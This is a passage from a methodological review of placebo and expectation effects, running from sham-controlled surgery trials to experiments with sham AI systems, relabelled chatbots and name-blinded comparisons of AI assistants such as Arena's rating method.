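Rajkumar and colleagues compare the benefit with that of a single full-dose angina drug, which adds about 48 to 55 seconds on a treadmill, so a stent does about as well as one drug. In an unblinded trial three decades earlier, balloon angioplasty, an older procedure without a stent, appeared to add 96 seconds. Patients and equipment have changed since, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it would be surprising if the older procedure really worked better. In ORBITA-2, 59% of the patients who had the procedure still had symptoms afterwards.

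The results of the two ORBITA trials are compatible because one measured what a stent adds to heavy medication and the other measured what it does with little or no medication. Guidelines reserve the procedure for patients whom drugs have not helped enough. Rajkumar and colleagues conclude from the two trials that these patients may have the least to gain from it.

### How often surgery beats a sham

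The reviews' results differ depending on what they count as surgery. Probst and colleagues accepted only trials with an incision and a sham that could have had no physical effect, and in eight of their ten trials surgery was not statistically superior to the sham. *The use of placebo in randomised surgical clinical trials* (Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues, 2013) also included procedures done through an endoscope without any cut. In the full version, published in 2014, surgery did better than the sham in 26 of 53 trials, usually by a small margin. The sham group improved in 39 of the 53, as *Justice for Placebo* also reports.

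Neither figure estimates what share of surgery works, because sham trials test an unrepresentative set of operations. Nobody runs a sham trial of setting a broken leg, for example. Guidance from a group led by Beard, who also led CSAW, suggests that sham controls may be most appropriate where the evidence for a procedure is poor, so the operations tested are mostly ones that somebody already doubted. They also tend to be operations for pain and other symptoms, which expectation can affect most.

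*Justice for Placebo* also suggests that procedures may produce larger placebo effects than pills. The direct evidence is thin. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* pooled three trials, with 556 participants, that had both a sham group and a group without surgery. The sham groups did better by 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.51. Krogsbøll and colleagues, using trials mostly outside surgery, found that placebo beat no treatment by 0.20, which is well inside that range. The comparison is rough, because some patients who avoid surgery get exercise or other care that may help them.

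The same review compared trials that used a sham with trials that used a non-operative control. If expectation inflates the results of open trials, surgery should look less effective against a sham. It did, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.17. The two sets of trials covered different operations, which could hide a real difference. When the reviewers looked at single procedures, vertebroplasty and a preventive sling operation for incontinence both had significantly smaller effects in the sham-controlled trials. It seems that open trials can badly exaggerate the benefit of a particular operation, even if the average exaggeration across surgery is modest or too variable to estimate precisely.

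A sham can also make surgery look worse than it is. *Updating UK clinical guidelines to incorporate the placebo effect in peri-operative care* points out that real operations cause more adverse effects than shams do, and questions whether the two are properly matched. Soreness from the real operation could cancel out a benefit in the first weeks, which is a reason to follow patients for longer, as the Finnish trials did. But that soreness is unlikely to explain why an operation is still no better than a sham after ten years.

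In randomised trials of sham surgery, more sham patients improved on subjective outcomes, which they report themselves (42.8%), than on objective ones, which others measure (27.1%). Their pain fell by 0.34 standard deviations at one month but by only 0.22 overall, and the improvement faded similarly in Moseley's sham group. For continuous outcomes, the average change was 0.12 standard deviations on subjective measures and −0.01 on objective ones, though the interval around the subjective figure included zero.

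Expectation and politeness would both produce this pattern, since they change what patients report more easily than they change scans or timed tests. Regression to the mean would produce it too, because surgical trials usually select people for bad symptoms, not for bad results on the objective measures. An untreated group like CSAW's would show how much each kind of measure changes without an operation.

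## Measuring expectation with an AI system that does nothing

Researchers can use a sham AI much as surgeons use a sham operation. They tell people that a system is helping them with a task and show them an interface that seems to confirm this, but no AI is running. They then compare the results with those from the same task when people believe the system is off.

This design compares a sham with no treatment, so any difference combines the effects of expectation, politeness and presentation. Kosch and colleagues call it a placebo study and reserve "placebo-controlled" for studies that also test something that works.

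### Building a convincing sham

The cover story should promise help that people can't easily check. Kosch and colleagues asked online participants to unscramble words, and told some of them that an AI would read their pulse and facial expression through the webcam to estimate their stress and adjust the puzzles' difficulty. Participants could see their webcam picture, but the software recorded nothing and chose the puzzles at random. In the first of two experiments, the words ran from three to eight letters, so someone who believed the story could always notice a change in difficulty.

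Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did the same with timing. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. Electrodes on two fingers supposedly let an AI called Adaptimind match the pace of the task to their stress. In fact, the gaps between letters were random whether the screen showed the AI as active or inactive. Both teams also presented ordinary practice as "calibration" of the system.

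Props and delays make the story more believable. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, fitted card players with a cap that records the brain's electrical activity and told them it would control inaudible sounds that would sharpen their thinking. The players took a hearing test and then waited two minutes at a loading screen while the sounds supposedly started.

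von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave an ordinary office mouse two fake AI features. One supposedly predicted where the cursor was going and smoothed its path. The researchers pretended to connect to a real forecasting model and staged a small set-up error on the way. For the other, participants took off their watches and rested their left hand on a "biosensor" that measured nothing.

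A sham study also needs to check that participants understood what they were told about the system and that they believed it. Of the 349 people who finished Kosch's first experiment, the team excluded the 75 who got at least one of three easy questions about the set-up wrong. The results therefore describe people who read instructions, unlike many users of real products.

Checks on whether participants believed in the AI are harder to interpret. In the letter experiment, 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed in it, 27 had partly believed and 10 had not. In the card experiment, 14 of 27 said they had fully believed and 11 reported minor doubts. Both teams asked after revealing the deception, when people may not want to admit that it fooled them. Von Felten's team asked before revealing it, and none of the 28 participants reported any suspicion, though some may have been reluctant to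 accuse an interviewer of lying. Collins points out in *The AI behind the curtain* that people who have learned of a deception in one experiment trust the next one less, so participants' earlier experience may matter too.

All four teams explained the deception at the end and let people withdraw their data. One of Villa's 30 recruits did so. The experimenter did not know who had refused, and refusing did not affect anyone's pay.

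| Study (people analysed) | Expected beforehand, sham on v off | Reported afterwards | Performance or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment (255) | Higher for one of two AI stories | Higher for the same story | No clear difference |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment (75) | 24.4 v 21.1 puzzles solved out of 40 | Own performance rated higher with the sham | 61.2% v 60.8% correct |
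| Kloft and colleagues (64) | About 18 more correct letters out of 200 | About 7 more | 604 v 611 milliseconds |
| Villa and colleagues (27) | 480 v 347 points | Close to neutral | No overall change in risk-taking |
| von Felten and colleagues (28) | 5.6 (both shams) v 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 7 | No reliable difference in workload or usability | 5.57 and 5.60 v 5.54 bits per second |

### What people expected

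Expectations rose in every study. Von Felten's participants rated how well they expected to do with each version of the mouse compared with the others, and both AI versions scored about two points above the plain one. The biosensor had a more elaborate story but raised expectations no more than the prediction software did.

The results of Kosch's first experiment were less clear. One group heard that there was no adaptation, one heard about the webcam AI, and one heard that wrong answers would bring easier puzzles. Only the third group clearly expected to do better than the first. The webcam story did raise expectations in the second experiment, in which each person solved 40 puzzles with the sham and 40 without it.

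In that second experiment, people expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the sham AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. On average, their predictions were about right with the sham and too low without it. Some of the gap between the two predictions may therefore have come from people losing confidence when the AI was off, not only from the AI raising their hopes.

Kloft and colleagues tried to lower expectations by telling 33 participants that Adaptimind's first users had performed worse and felt more stressed, and that the system was unreliable and risky. The other 31 read that it had helped its first users and was reliable and safe. Both groups expected to do better with the system, and the researchers concluded that people's faith in AI is robust to negative descriptions.

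That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. The negative group rated their overall performance with the AI about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the interval around that difference only just included zero. With 64 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the description. The team also tested most of the negative group before starting on the positive one, so the two groups were not properly randomised. Everyone first read that people work better when a task's difficulty fits their stress level, and that "our team" had therefore built a system to do this. The negative group therefore had a good reason to expect help before they read the negative description.

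An online follow-up with 90 people tested whether participants had failed to take in the warning. Everyone read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Participants who weren't given the questions expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI. Those who had to answer them expected about three more, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Understanding the warning removed much of the optimism, but this group still expected to be somewhat faster and to do slightly better overall. Some participants explained that an AI programmed for a task would surely help with it.

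### What people reported afterwards

All four teams used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding, hurried and frustrating a task felt. None found a reliable difference in overall workload. In Kosch's second experiment, participants reported more effort with the sham (71.8 against 66.8), though the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). On this evidence, believing that an AI is helping does not make work feel easier.

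The results were different when participants were asked about their own performance. In Kosch's second experiment, people still rated their performance higher with the sham after using it. In the letter experiment, they still believed after the task that they had got more letters right with the AI on. The team reported an average gap of 12.7 letters across the estimates made before and after the task, but its statistical model implies that the gap shrank from about 18 before the task to about 7 after it. The real gap was between one and two letters.

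Villa and colleagues concluded that players still believed in the brain cap after the card game, but the evidence for this is weak. They asked players whether they did better with the cap, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and tested the average against a neutral value of 3, although the middle of that scale is 4. The average was clearly above 4 before the game, at 4.8, but the 4.4 afterwards is not clearly above 4 with 27 people. Players gave an average of 4.1 to the statement that the cap had improved their performance, which is almost exactly neutral.

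People may also think a system is doing things that it isn't. Kosch's webcam group was more inclined than the group without help to say that the puzzles had adapted to their stress (19.1 against 15.1 on a scale from 5 to 35). Both scores are below the midpoint of 20, so the webcam group was perhaps less sceptical rather than convinced. Von Felten's participants were more definite in interviews, although the mouse and its settings stayed the same throughout. Many called the "predictive" mouse smoother or faster, one liked making smaller hand movements, and a few complained that it made them overshoot.

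Their questionnaires recorded none of this. Usability was 83.2 out of 100 for the plain mouse, 82.7 for the predictive one and 73.3 for the biosensor. The drop for the biosensor was significant in one statistical test (P = 0.02) but not in another that suited the data better (P = 0.10). If the drop is real, the prop may have caused it, because only the biosensor required people to keep their other hand still, and one participant mentioned having to concentrate on it. A better sham would have kept the hand on the sensor in all three conditions and changed only the description.

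### How people performed

The mouse experiment has the most careful measure of performance, throughput, which is based on Fitts' law (1954). The law describes how long people take to point at things. A target of width W at distance D has a difficulty of log₂(2D/W) bits, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Movement time rises nearly linearly with difficulty. Throughput is difficulty divided by time, in bits per second. Researchers adjust the width for how widely the clicks scatter, so that people can't raise their score by rushing and missing.

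Each of the 28 participants made 675 clicks, 225 with each version of the mouse, on 15 combinations of width and distance. Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, 5.57 with the predictive one and 5.60 with the biosensor. Error rates were 9.0%, 8.2% and 9.0%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Kosch's puzzle solvers did no better either. In the first experiment, the webcam group got 67.6% right, the group told about error-based adaptation 71.1%, and the group without help 70.6%. People who expected more did tend to solve more, with a correlation of 0.25 overall, 0.40 in the webcam group and 0.12 in the group without help. Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect on performance. But people who are good at word puzzles probably know it, which could explain the correlation, and with groups of about 80, the difference between 0.40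 and 0.12 could be due to chance.

The second experiment partly addresses the point about skill, because it compared each person with themselves. People who expected a larger gain from the AI tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.28). Practice could still explain this, since people who got the AI second may have expected to do better because they had warmed up, and then done better for the same reason. Von Felten's team looked for a link between expectation and throughput and found none.

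Only the letter experiment reported that a sham AI directly improved performance. With the sham, people responded in 604 milliseconds and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% without it. Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence to a threshold. In this model, people with the sham AI gathered evidence about 6% faster and waited for about 2% more of it before deciding, which would make them quicker and slightly more careful.

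There are reasons to doubt this result. The analysis of reaction times covered 58 people and over 22,000 key presses. It allowed people to differ in their general speed but assumed that the sham affected everyone equally, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The reported effect size of 0.12 standard deviations gives a t value of about 0.9 (0.12 × √58) in a simple test on the 58 people's averages, but significance requires about 2. The team had also planned to analyse the positive and negative groups separately, but pooled them after seeing that both expected to do well. The effect also didn't depend on whether people said they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it.

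Villa's card game measured risk-taking instead of skill, by counting how many cards a player turned over. Players saw 27 cards face up for a second, watched them shuffle too fast to follow, and then turned them over one by one. Most cards won points, but one or three of them lost 250 or 750. Players did not clearly turn over more cards when they thought the cap was working. Those who expected the largest gain from the cap did take more risks with it, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to expect more, so something else about these players may explain the difference. Aalto University's press release, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, says that players' belief in the cap "made them take on greater risks", which the study's analysis doesn't support as a general statement.

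### Why the results conflict

The two studies disagree less about performance than they seem to. Kloft's participants were about 1% faster with the sham, and von Felten's had about 1% higher throughput with the biosensor, but only one team called its difference an effect. Although speed and throughput aren't equivalent measures, both differences could well reflect the same very small effect, or noise.

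None of the studies was large enough to settle this. Von Felten's team chose a sample size of 28 to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A study in which everyone tries both conditions would need about 545 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

The type of task probably matters too. Trying harder may help people respond faster to a flashing letter, but it can't show them a word they fail to see in jumbled letters. People are so used to pointing with a mouse that they may have little room to improve. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and nobody has given the same people the same sham with all three tasks.

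The wording of the question seems to explain participants' later reports better than the quality of the scale does. Von Felten and colleagues criticise improvised measures and used tested questionnaires, which is generally good practice. But they measured expectations by asking people to compare the versions of the mouse, then afterwards asked about each version separately and never repeated the comparison. Kosch's team asked about performance in much the same words before and after use, and found a lasting difference. If von Felten's team had done the same, the enthusiasm in their interviews might have shown up in the ratings.

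Letting everyone try both conditions removes stable differences between people from the comparison, so a small sample is more likely to detect an effect. This may be why the webcam story worked only in Kosch's second experiment. Trying both conditions also shows people which comparison the researchers care about, which encourages polite answers. Kloft's team argues that politeness can't explain its results, because people praised the AI even after reading that it was harmful. But participants knew that the researchers had built Adaptimind, and people in the Bangalore phone interviews readily favoured the interviewer's own device.

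Practice also complicates the comparison. In the letter experiment, people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first, about three times the supposed effect of the AI. Alternating which condition comes first balances this out on average but leaves more noise around a small difference.

### What a sham AI cannot show

None of these experiments included a group with a working AI, so they can't show how much a real adaptive system would help, what share of its apparent benefit would come from expectation, or whether the effects of the system and of expectation simply add up. A working system would keep giving users evidence that their hopes were justified, which might strengthen the effect of expectation, or it might leave less for expectation to improve.

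Villa and colleagues recommend comparing a working system, a sham and a control in one study. Von Felten's team left out the working system because each participant tried every condition, and getting real help in one could have affected how they approached the next. Giving each condition to a different group would avoid this but require many more people. A group that never hears about AI would also be useful, because people who know that the AI is off may feel that they are missing something, as untreated patients do. Kosch's puzzle solvers may have felt this way.

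Robin Welsch, who worked on all of these studies except von Felten's, suggests in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies of how people use computers may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. That seems likely for studies that rely on what users expect, or on how well they think they did. The bias in measured performance appears to be around 1% at most in these tasks, so it could hardly account for a large gain in speed or accuracy. The sessions lasted about 15 to 70 minutes, so the studies can't show whether people would still think a sham was helping them after a month.

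The method suits only systems whose work users can't see, such as one that adjusts the pace of a task or the path of a cursor. Users would notice that a chatbot did nothing as soon as they asked it a question. To measure expectation with chatbots, researchers have to give everyone a working assistant and vary what they tell participants about it.

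## Giving the same assistant different descriptions

In a label swap experiment, everyone uses the same working assistant, but people read different descriptions of it. Researchers assign the descriptions at random and compare what people then do and report.

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, gave all participants the same conversational AI but told them different things about its motives. The experiment, described in Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, used a mental health support chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. One group heard that the chatbot was caring, another that it had no motives, and the third that it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service.

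Most people in the first group said afterwards that the chatbot was caring. They also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the other groups did. Only 24% of those who had been told it was manipulative saw it as malicious.

That last figure shows that researchers can randomise what people hear but not what they believe. In their abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare people by the motive they perceived in the chatbot, which is weaker evidence than comparing them by the description they heard. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might decide both that the chatbot cared and that it was effective, without either opinion causing the other. The differences Axios reports between the three groups avoid this problem.

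The descriptions also changed the conversations, which became more positive among people who expected a caring chatbot and more negative among those who expected manipulation. Because a chatbot responds to what people type, the groups ended up reading different answers from the same system. Swapping the labels on an interactive system therefore measures the total effect of the description, including any real change in the answers. To measure only the description's effect on judgement, researchers can show everyone the same finished conversation.

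A label effect is the difference in ratings between two descriptions, so a study that compares only "flagship" with "outdated" can't show whether the praise raised ratings or the criticism lowered them. Adding a group that reads an accurate description helps, though even these people already have their own ideas about AI.

People may also not notice the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an "AI-generated" note on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to its ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled any mention of a source. If a label shifted ratings by 0.3 standard deviations among people who noticed it and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.13 standard deviations, which a study could easily miss.

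As in a sham study, researchers need to check whether participants noticed the label. They shouldn't drop everyone who missed it, because attentive readers may rate things differently from the others. It is safer to report the result for all participants, along with the share who noticed the label.

### Six models under true and false descriptions

An experiment published in July 2026 varied both the label and the model, extending the balanced placebo design from four cells to nine. The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each person one of six language models: a top, a middle and a bottom model from each of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Before starting, each person saw a landing page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it.

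| | Described as top | Described as middle | Described as bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really top | Matched | Undersold | Undersold |
| Really middle | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
| Really bottom | Oversold | Oversold | Matched |

Each cell had 18 people, nine for each model family. Everyone did the same three tasks in the same order, with a $10 bonus for the best result on each. First, they tried to get the chatbot to reproduce a target image. Next, they used it to write to a Dr Rogers, who was hiring someone to sell office furniture. Finally, they turned strings of letters such as BLMPF into funny acronyms.

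The team removed and replaced ten people who had ignored the tasks or barely tried. It made those decisions from the conversation logs, before analysing any results and without knowing which description each person had read.

Participants rated the model on two questionnaires before and after the tasks. One used a scale from 1 to 5 and mainly covered how useful and easy to use the model was. The other used a scale from 1 to 7 and mostly covered how intelligent the model seemed. The ratings before use show whether the landing page worked.

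| Gap before use, in standard deviations | Usefulness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold minus undersold | 0.43 (p = 0.029) | 0.66 (p = 0.0009) |
| Oversold minus matched | 0.24 (p = 0.218) | 0.12 (p = 0.532) |
| Undersold minus matched | −0.14 (p = 0.467) | −0.53 (p = 0.007) |

The researchers did not correct these p-values for the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, a simple correction would require p below about 0.008. Both significant gaps in intelligence meet that threshold, but the one in usefulness does not. The page clearly changed people's expectations of the model's intelligence, and it seems to have done so mostly by lowering them in the undersold group. Perhaps people already expected a lot from any well-known chatbot.

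### Whether the gap outlasted use

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed once people had used the models, but the researchers conclude that people were still rating the description more than the product. They extend this conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, which often hide the models' names. The conclusion depends on how large the gap remained after use, and the experiment was too small to measure a modest gap well.

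With 54 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.38 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The usefulness gap started at 0.43, so it would lose significance if it shrank by more than about a ninth, while the intelligence gap could shrink by about two fifths and stay significant. Any evidence that the effect on usefulness lasts can therefore only be weak. A nonsignificant result would also be weak evidence that it doesn't last, because a gap too small to be significant could still matter.

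The two groups had also used different models, because nobody can oversell a top model or undersell a bottom one. Of the 54 people in the oversold group, 36 had a bottom model and 18 had a middle one. In the undersold group, 36 had a top model and 18 had a middle one. This doesn't affect ratings before use. But the gap might have narrowed afterwards because the effect of the description had worn off, or because most of the oversold people had just used a weaker assistant.

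Comparing the people who read "top" with those who read "bottom" would be cleaner than comparing the oversold and undersold groups. Each column of the first table contains 18 people with each level of model, so these two groups had the same mix of real systems, and comparing them would isolate the effect of the description both before and after use. It would also contrast the two most different descriptions, whereas a third of the oversold group and a third of the undersold group read "middle".

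### Prompts changed, but the quality of the work did not clearly follow

People also wrote to the models differently. The oversold group was more likely to give orders, while the undersold group wrote longer prompts and treated the model more like a partner. One oversold participant sent short commands in quick succession, while an undersold one sent fewer, longer messages and thought more between them.

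The difference was largest in the acronym task, which was the most open-ended of the three but also always came last. Either the type of task or the time people had spent with the model could explain the result. The team tracked 17 measures of behaviour on each task, 51 in all. Even if the descriptions had changed nothing, two or three would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance.

A language model classified the prompts as directive or collaborative, and its labels agreed only modestly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers note that the classifier wasn't given the description each person had read, so its mistakes should shrink any difference between the groups rather than create one. This is generally right, but it could fail if the classifier tended to label long messages as collaborative, since the undersold group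 also wrote longer messages.

Another model, GPT-5, scored the finished images, messages and acronyms. Quality rose with the assistant's true model level (β = 0.44, p = 0.0006) but not detectably with the description (β = 0.14, p = 0.276). The coefficients appear to be the change in quality, in standard deviations, for each step up in model level or in description (from undersold to matched to oversold).

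The true level clearly mattered, and the description may have mattered a little. The p-value for the description's effect implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.38 per step, which is consistent with no effect or a fairly substantial one. Weaker models tended to be oversold and stronger ones undersold, which made the two effects harder to separate and the estimate less precise.

The scores were also noisy. Three people rated a sample of 54 submissions for each task, and GPT-5's scores correlated with their average at 0.30. The researchers note that the correlation between any two human raters was also about 0.30. But an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so a fourth person's ratings should have correlated with that average at about 0.41. GPT-5 fell short of that level because of the writing tasks.

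| Correlation with the average of three raters | GPT-5 | Expected from a fourth human |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Job message | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The top models' advantage appeared only in the two writing tasks, where GPT-5 was least reliable. The image task was unlikely to show it because the same image generator drew every picture. GPT-5's ratings also matched the human ratings more closely for work done with Claude models (0.48) than with GPT models (0.18), though the difference is uncertain at these sample sizes.

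Random scoring errors would not produce an advantage for the better models, so that finding is probably correct, unless GPT-5 rates the style of the stronger models more highly than people do. Random errors do make a small effect of the description harder to detect. On this evidence, people who were misinformed about a model did about as well with it as anyone else, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference.

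The result may also depend on the kind of task. The researchers contrast their writing tasks with advice-taking, where a person decides whether to accept a system's recommendation. A description that makes people trust the system more also leads them to accept more of its recommendations, including wrong ones, so it can directly change how many answers they get right. In the writing tasks, the model produced most of the text regardless of how people addressed it.

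### What changed people's impressions

The researchers also examined why individuals raised or lowered their ratings. How well people had done on the tasks barely correlated with the change in their ratings (−0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence). Changes in confidence correlated more strongly (0.47 and 0.36), as did how far the model had met people's expectations (0.47 and 0.50). The last four correlations all had p-values below 0.001, so multiple testing is not a serious worry.

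Change scores are less clear because they depend on the starting score. In an invented example, the oversold group gives the model an average starting rating of 4.4 out of 5, and the undersold group gives it 4.0. After use, both groups give it an average of 4.2. The oversold group's rating has dropped by 0.2 and the undersold group's has risen by 0.2, so their change scores differ by 0.4. This difference is just the original gap with its sign reversed, even though the groups' average ratings are now the same.

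Similarly, if individuals' ratings before and after use have the same spread and correlate at r, the change correlates with the starting rating at −√((1 − r)/2), which is −0.5 if r is 0.5. People who begin with unusually high ratings will therefore tend to lower them, partly through regression to the mean, even if they all have much the same experience.

The finding about expectations depends partly on where people start, because their starting expectations influence both how much their ratings change and whether they say the model met expectations. Someone who expects little will give a low first rating and be easy to impress, while someone who expects a lot will give a high first rating and is more likely to feel let down.

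The researchers reply that they took the two measures at different times and on different scales, so the link between them is not automatic. That addresses the overlap in wording, but the measures still share a starting point. Analysing the final rating while adjusting for the initial one would be better, though errors in the initial rating would keep this from fully solving the problem.

They also describe the confidence measure as fully independent of opinions about the model, because it asks about the person's own ability. But all eight of its statements mention the chatbot, such as "I believe I succeeded at the image generation task using the chatbot," so someone who thinks the chatbot was good will probably agree with them. Confidence is also scored as a change, so optimism at the start could lower both changes.

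GPT-5's scores measured quality poorly, which may explain the weak result for performance more simply. Noise in one variable shrinks its correlation with any other. If the scores correlated with real quality at only 0.4, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 between quality and changed impressions would show up as 0.12, close to the 0.11 for intelligence. People may have responded to good work that GPT-5 scored too low. Quality probably made some difference to what they thought of a model, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise.

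### When people choose their own label

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) tested whether an energy label would persuade people to use a smaller, more efficient model, and whether those who did would then think less of it. 365 people in Britain chose between two invented models, both called Gregale. One had five stars for performance and the other had three. About half the participants also saw an energy rating like those on European fridges, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. Both ran on the same system, GPT-4o mini.

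Of the people who didn't see the energy rating, 4.7% chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who did. People were randomly assigned to see the rating or not, so this is good evidence that it changed their choices, at least in an experiment where nothing important depended on the quality of the answers.

Klesel and Messer then compared satisfaction within the energy-rating group. Median satisfaction was 6.00 among the 105 people who had picked five stars and 5.33 among the 68 who had picked three. Perceived quality was 5.33 and 5.00, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A randomly chosen five-star user would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen three-star user about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

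They call this a placebo effect, and the stars may well have caused it. But people chose their own model, so the two groups could have differed from the start. The energy rating had more influence on people with stronger environmental attitudes, which suggests that they were overrepresented among those who picked three stars. People with such attitudes may also be more critical of AI in general. People who cared less about the task might also have settled for three stars and been less pleased with any result.

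To reduce self-selection, Klesel and Messer limited the analysis to people who had seen the energy rating. This removes differences between that group and the control group, but the people in the first group still chose for themselves.

The randomized part of the experiment could partly check this. The energy rating raised the share of people using the three-star model by 34.6 percentage points. If using that model lowered satisfaction by 0.67 points, average satisfaction across everyone who saw the rating should be about 0.23 points lower than in the control group (0.346 × 0.67, treating the medians as averages). Klesel and Messer have published their data, so other researchers can test this.

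With 365 people, the check might miss a gap of 0.23, and the energy rating could affect satisfaction in other ways, such as by making users of the F-rated model feel guilty. A better experiment would assign the stars at random.

People's use of the two models did not differ significantly. The median user sent 4 prompts to the five-star model and 4.5 to the three-star one. The experiment had very little power to detect a difference, so this result doesn't conflict with the changes in prompting style in the six-model experiment.

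### "Old" and "new" side by side

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 48 participants tried both versions of each tool, one labelled "old" and the other "new". The versions differed in colour and font, but the researchers balanced which design got which label, as well as the order and position of the versions. A preference for one design therefore could not explain the preference for "new" tools, which reached 77%.

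Other measures changed much less. Ratings of the search engine were up to 7.1% higher under the "new" label. People missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard.

A large majority can prefer one version even if hardly anyone thinks it is much better. When two tools are identical, people who must choose between them have little besides the label to base their choice on, so even a slight influence from it can decide the choice for most of them. The 77% therefore measures how often the label decided the choice, not how much better the "new" version seemed.

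People rated the chatbot version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one. The ratings followed their preferences and not the label directly, so this difference is not the effect of the "new" label. A preference and a rating both express the same opinion, so they would tend to agree even if the labels had no influence. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, and some people may have preferred the version that happened to answer them better.

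The mouse and keyboard results suggest that a label can slightly affect performance, perhaps because people take more care with something new, but the evidence is mixed. Errors also fell by about 9% with the fake "predictive" mouse, but that drop was indistinguishable from chance. It would be worth replicating the "new" mouse result with more people before relying on it.

Participants in the side-by-side experiment saw both labels, so some may also have favoured the "new" version out of politeness, as in the Bangalore phone interviews. This is less likely in the six-model experiment, where each person saw only one description. That experiment is therefore probably better for estimating how a description affects someone who uses a single assistant, while the side-by-side experiment more closely resembles studies that ask people to compare a new prototype with an old one.

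Ma and colleagues measured how ready people were to adopt new technology and found that this did not explain the preference. Those who scored higher tended to perform better to begin with, but the label still affected their judgements. Recruiting experienced users would therefore not be a reliable substitute for hiding which version is new.

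## Comparing different assistants with their names hidden

When two assistants really differ, people's choices in an open comparison reflect both the quality of the answers and the assistants' reputations. Identity blinding hides the names and leaves the answers unchanged, so people choose between answer A and answer B without knowing which system wrote which.

### How to run the comparison

The people who will use the assistant should write the prompts, preferably about things they want to know or get done. They can then judge whether an answer helped them, which is hard to do with somebody else's question.

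Software sends each prompt to both assistants and randomly chooses which answer goes on the left each time, because people can favour one side. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a bias towards the left-hand answer in some of the 2026 votes on Arena, a public website where people compare AI models. If each assistant appears on the left half the time, this bias can't favour either of them on average.

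Companies usually put hidden system instructions before the user's prompt to set an assistant's tone, response length and rules. Investigators should give both assistants the same instructions if they want to compare the underlying models, but leave each product's own instructions in place if they want to compare the products people can use. The two comparisons may have different winners, so investigators should state which one they made.

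Response speed can reveal which assistant is answering or influence the vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that shows both answers as the models write them. Answers that took longer to load tended to win. Scale AI suggests that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something else about the slower models could explain the result. Unless speed is part of the comparison, investigators can avoid the problem by showing neither answer until both are complete.

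Voters need to be able to choose A, B, a tie or "both bad". Without a tie option, people who see no difference have to choose a winner. The software should reveal the names only after it has recorded the vote. Scale AI also lets users skip a comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't drop awkward ones.

A good first answer doesn't guarantee a good conversation. Investigators can let people continue with both assistants before voting, but each follow-up message then has to suit two answers. For longer use, it is probably better to give each person one assistant under a neutral name for a whole conversation, or a week, and then the other. Half the participants should start with each assistant. This design produces fewer comparisons and relies more on participants' memory, but it can reveal problems that a single answer can't, such as an assistant that repeats itself.

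### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes on pairs of answers from anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after each vote, and only votes cast while the names were hidden count towards the ranking. The site then draws two new models, even if the user stays in the same chat.

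Most pairs of models meet only occasionally, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to combine all the votes. This gives each AI model a rating, R, and predicts the chance that A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. *RSI Arena* (2026), whose ratings use the same scale, notes that a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

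The model can also compare assistants that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes and B beats C in 64 of 100. The odds are 64/36, or 1.78 to 1, in both cases. The model multiplies them, so A should beat C at odds of 3.16 to 1, or in 76% of votes.

Real votes may not follow this pattern. If A and C meet 100 times and A wins only 60, no set of ratings can match all three results. The best-fitting ratings are 1,057 for A, 1,000 for B and 943 for C.

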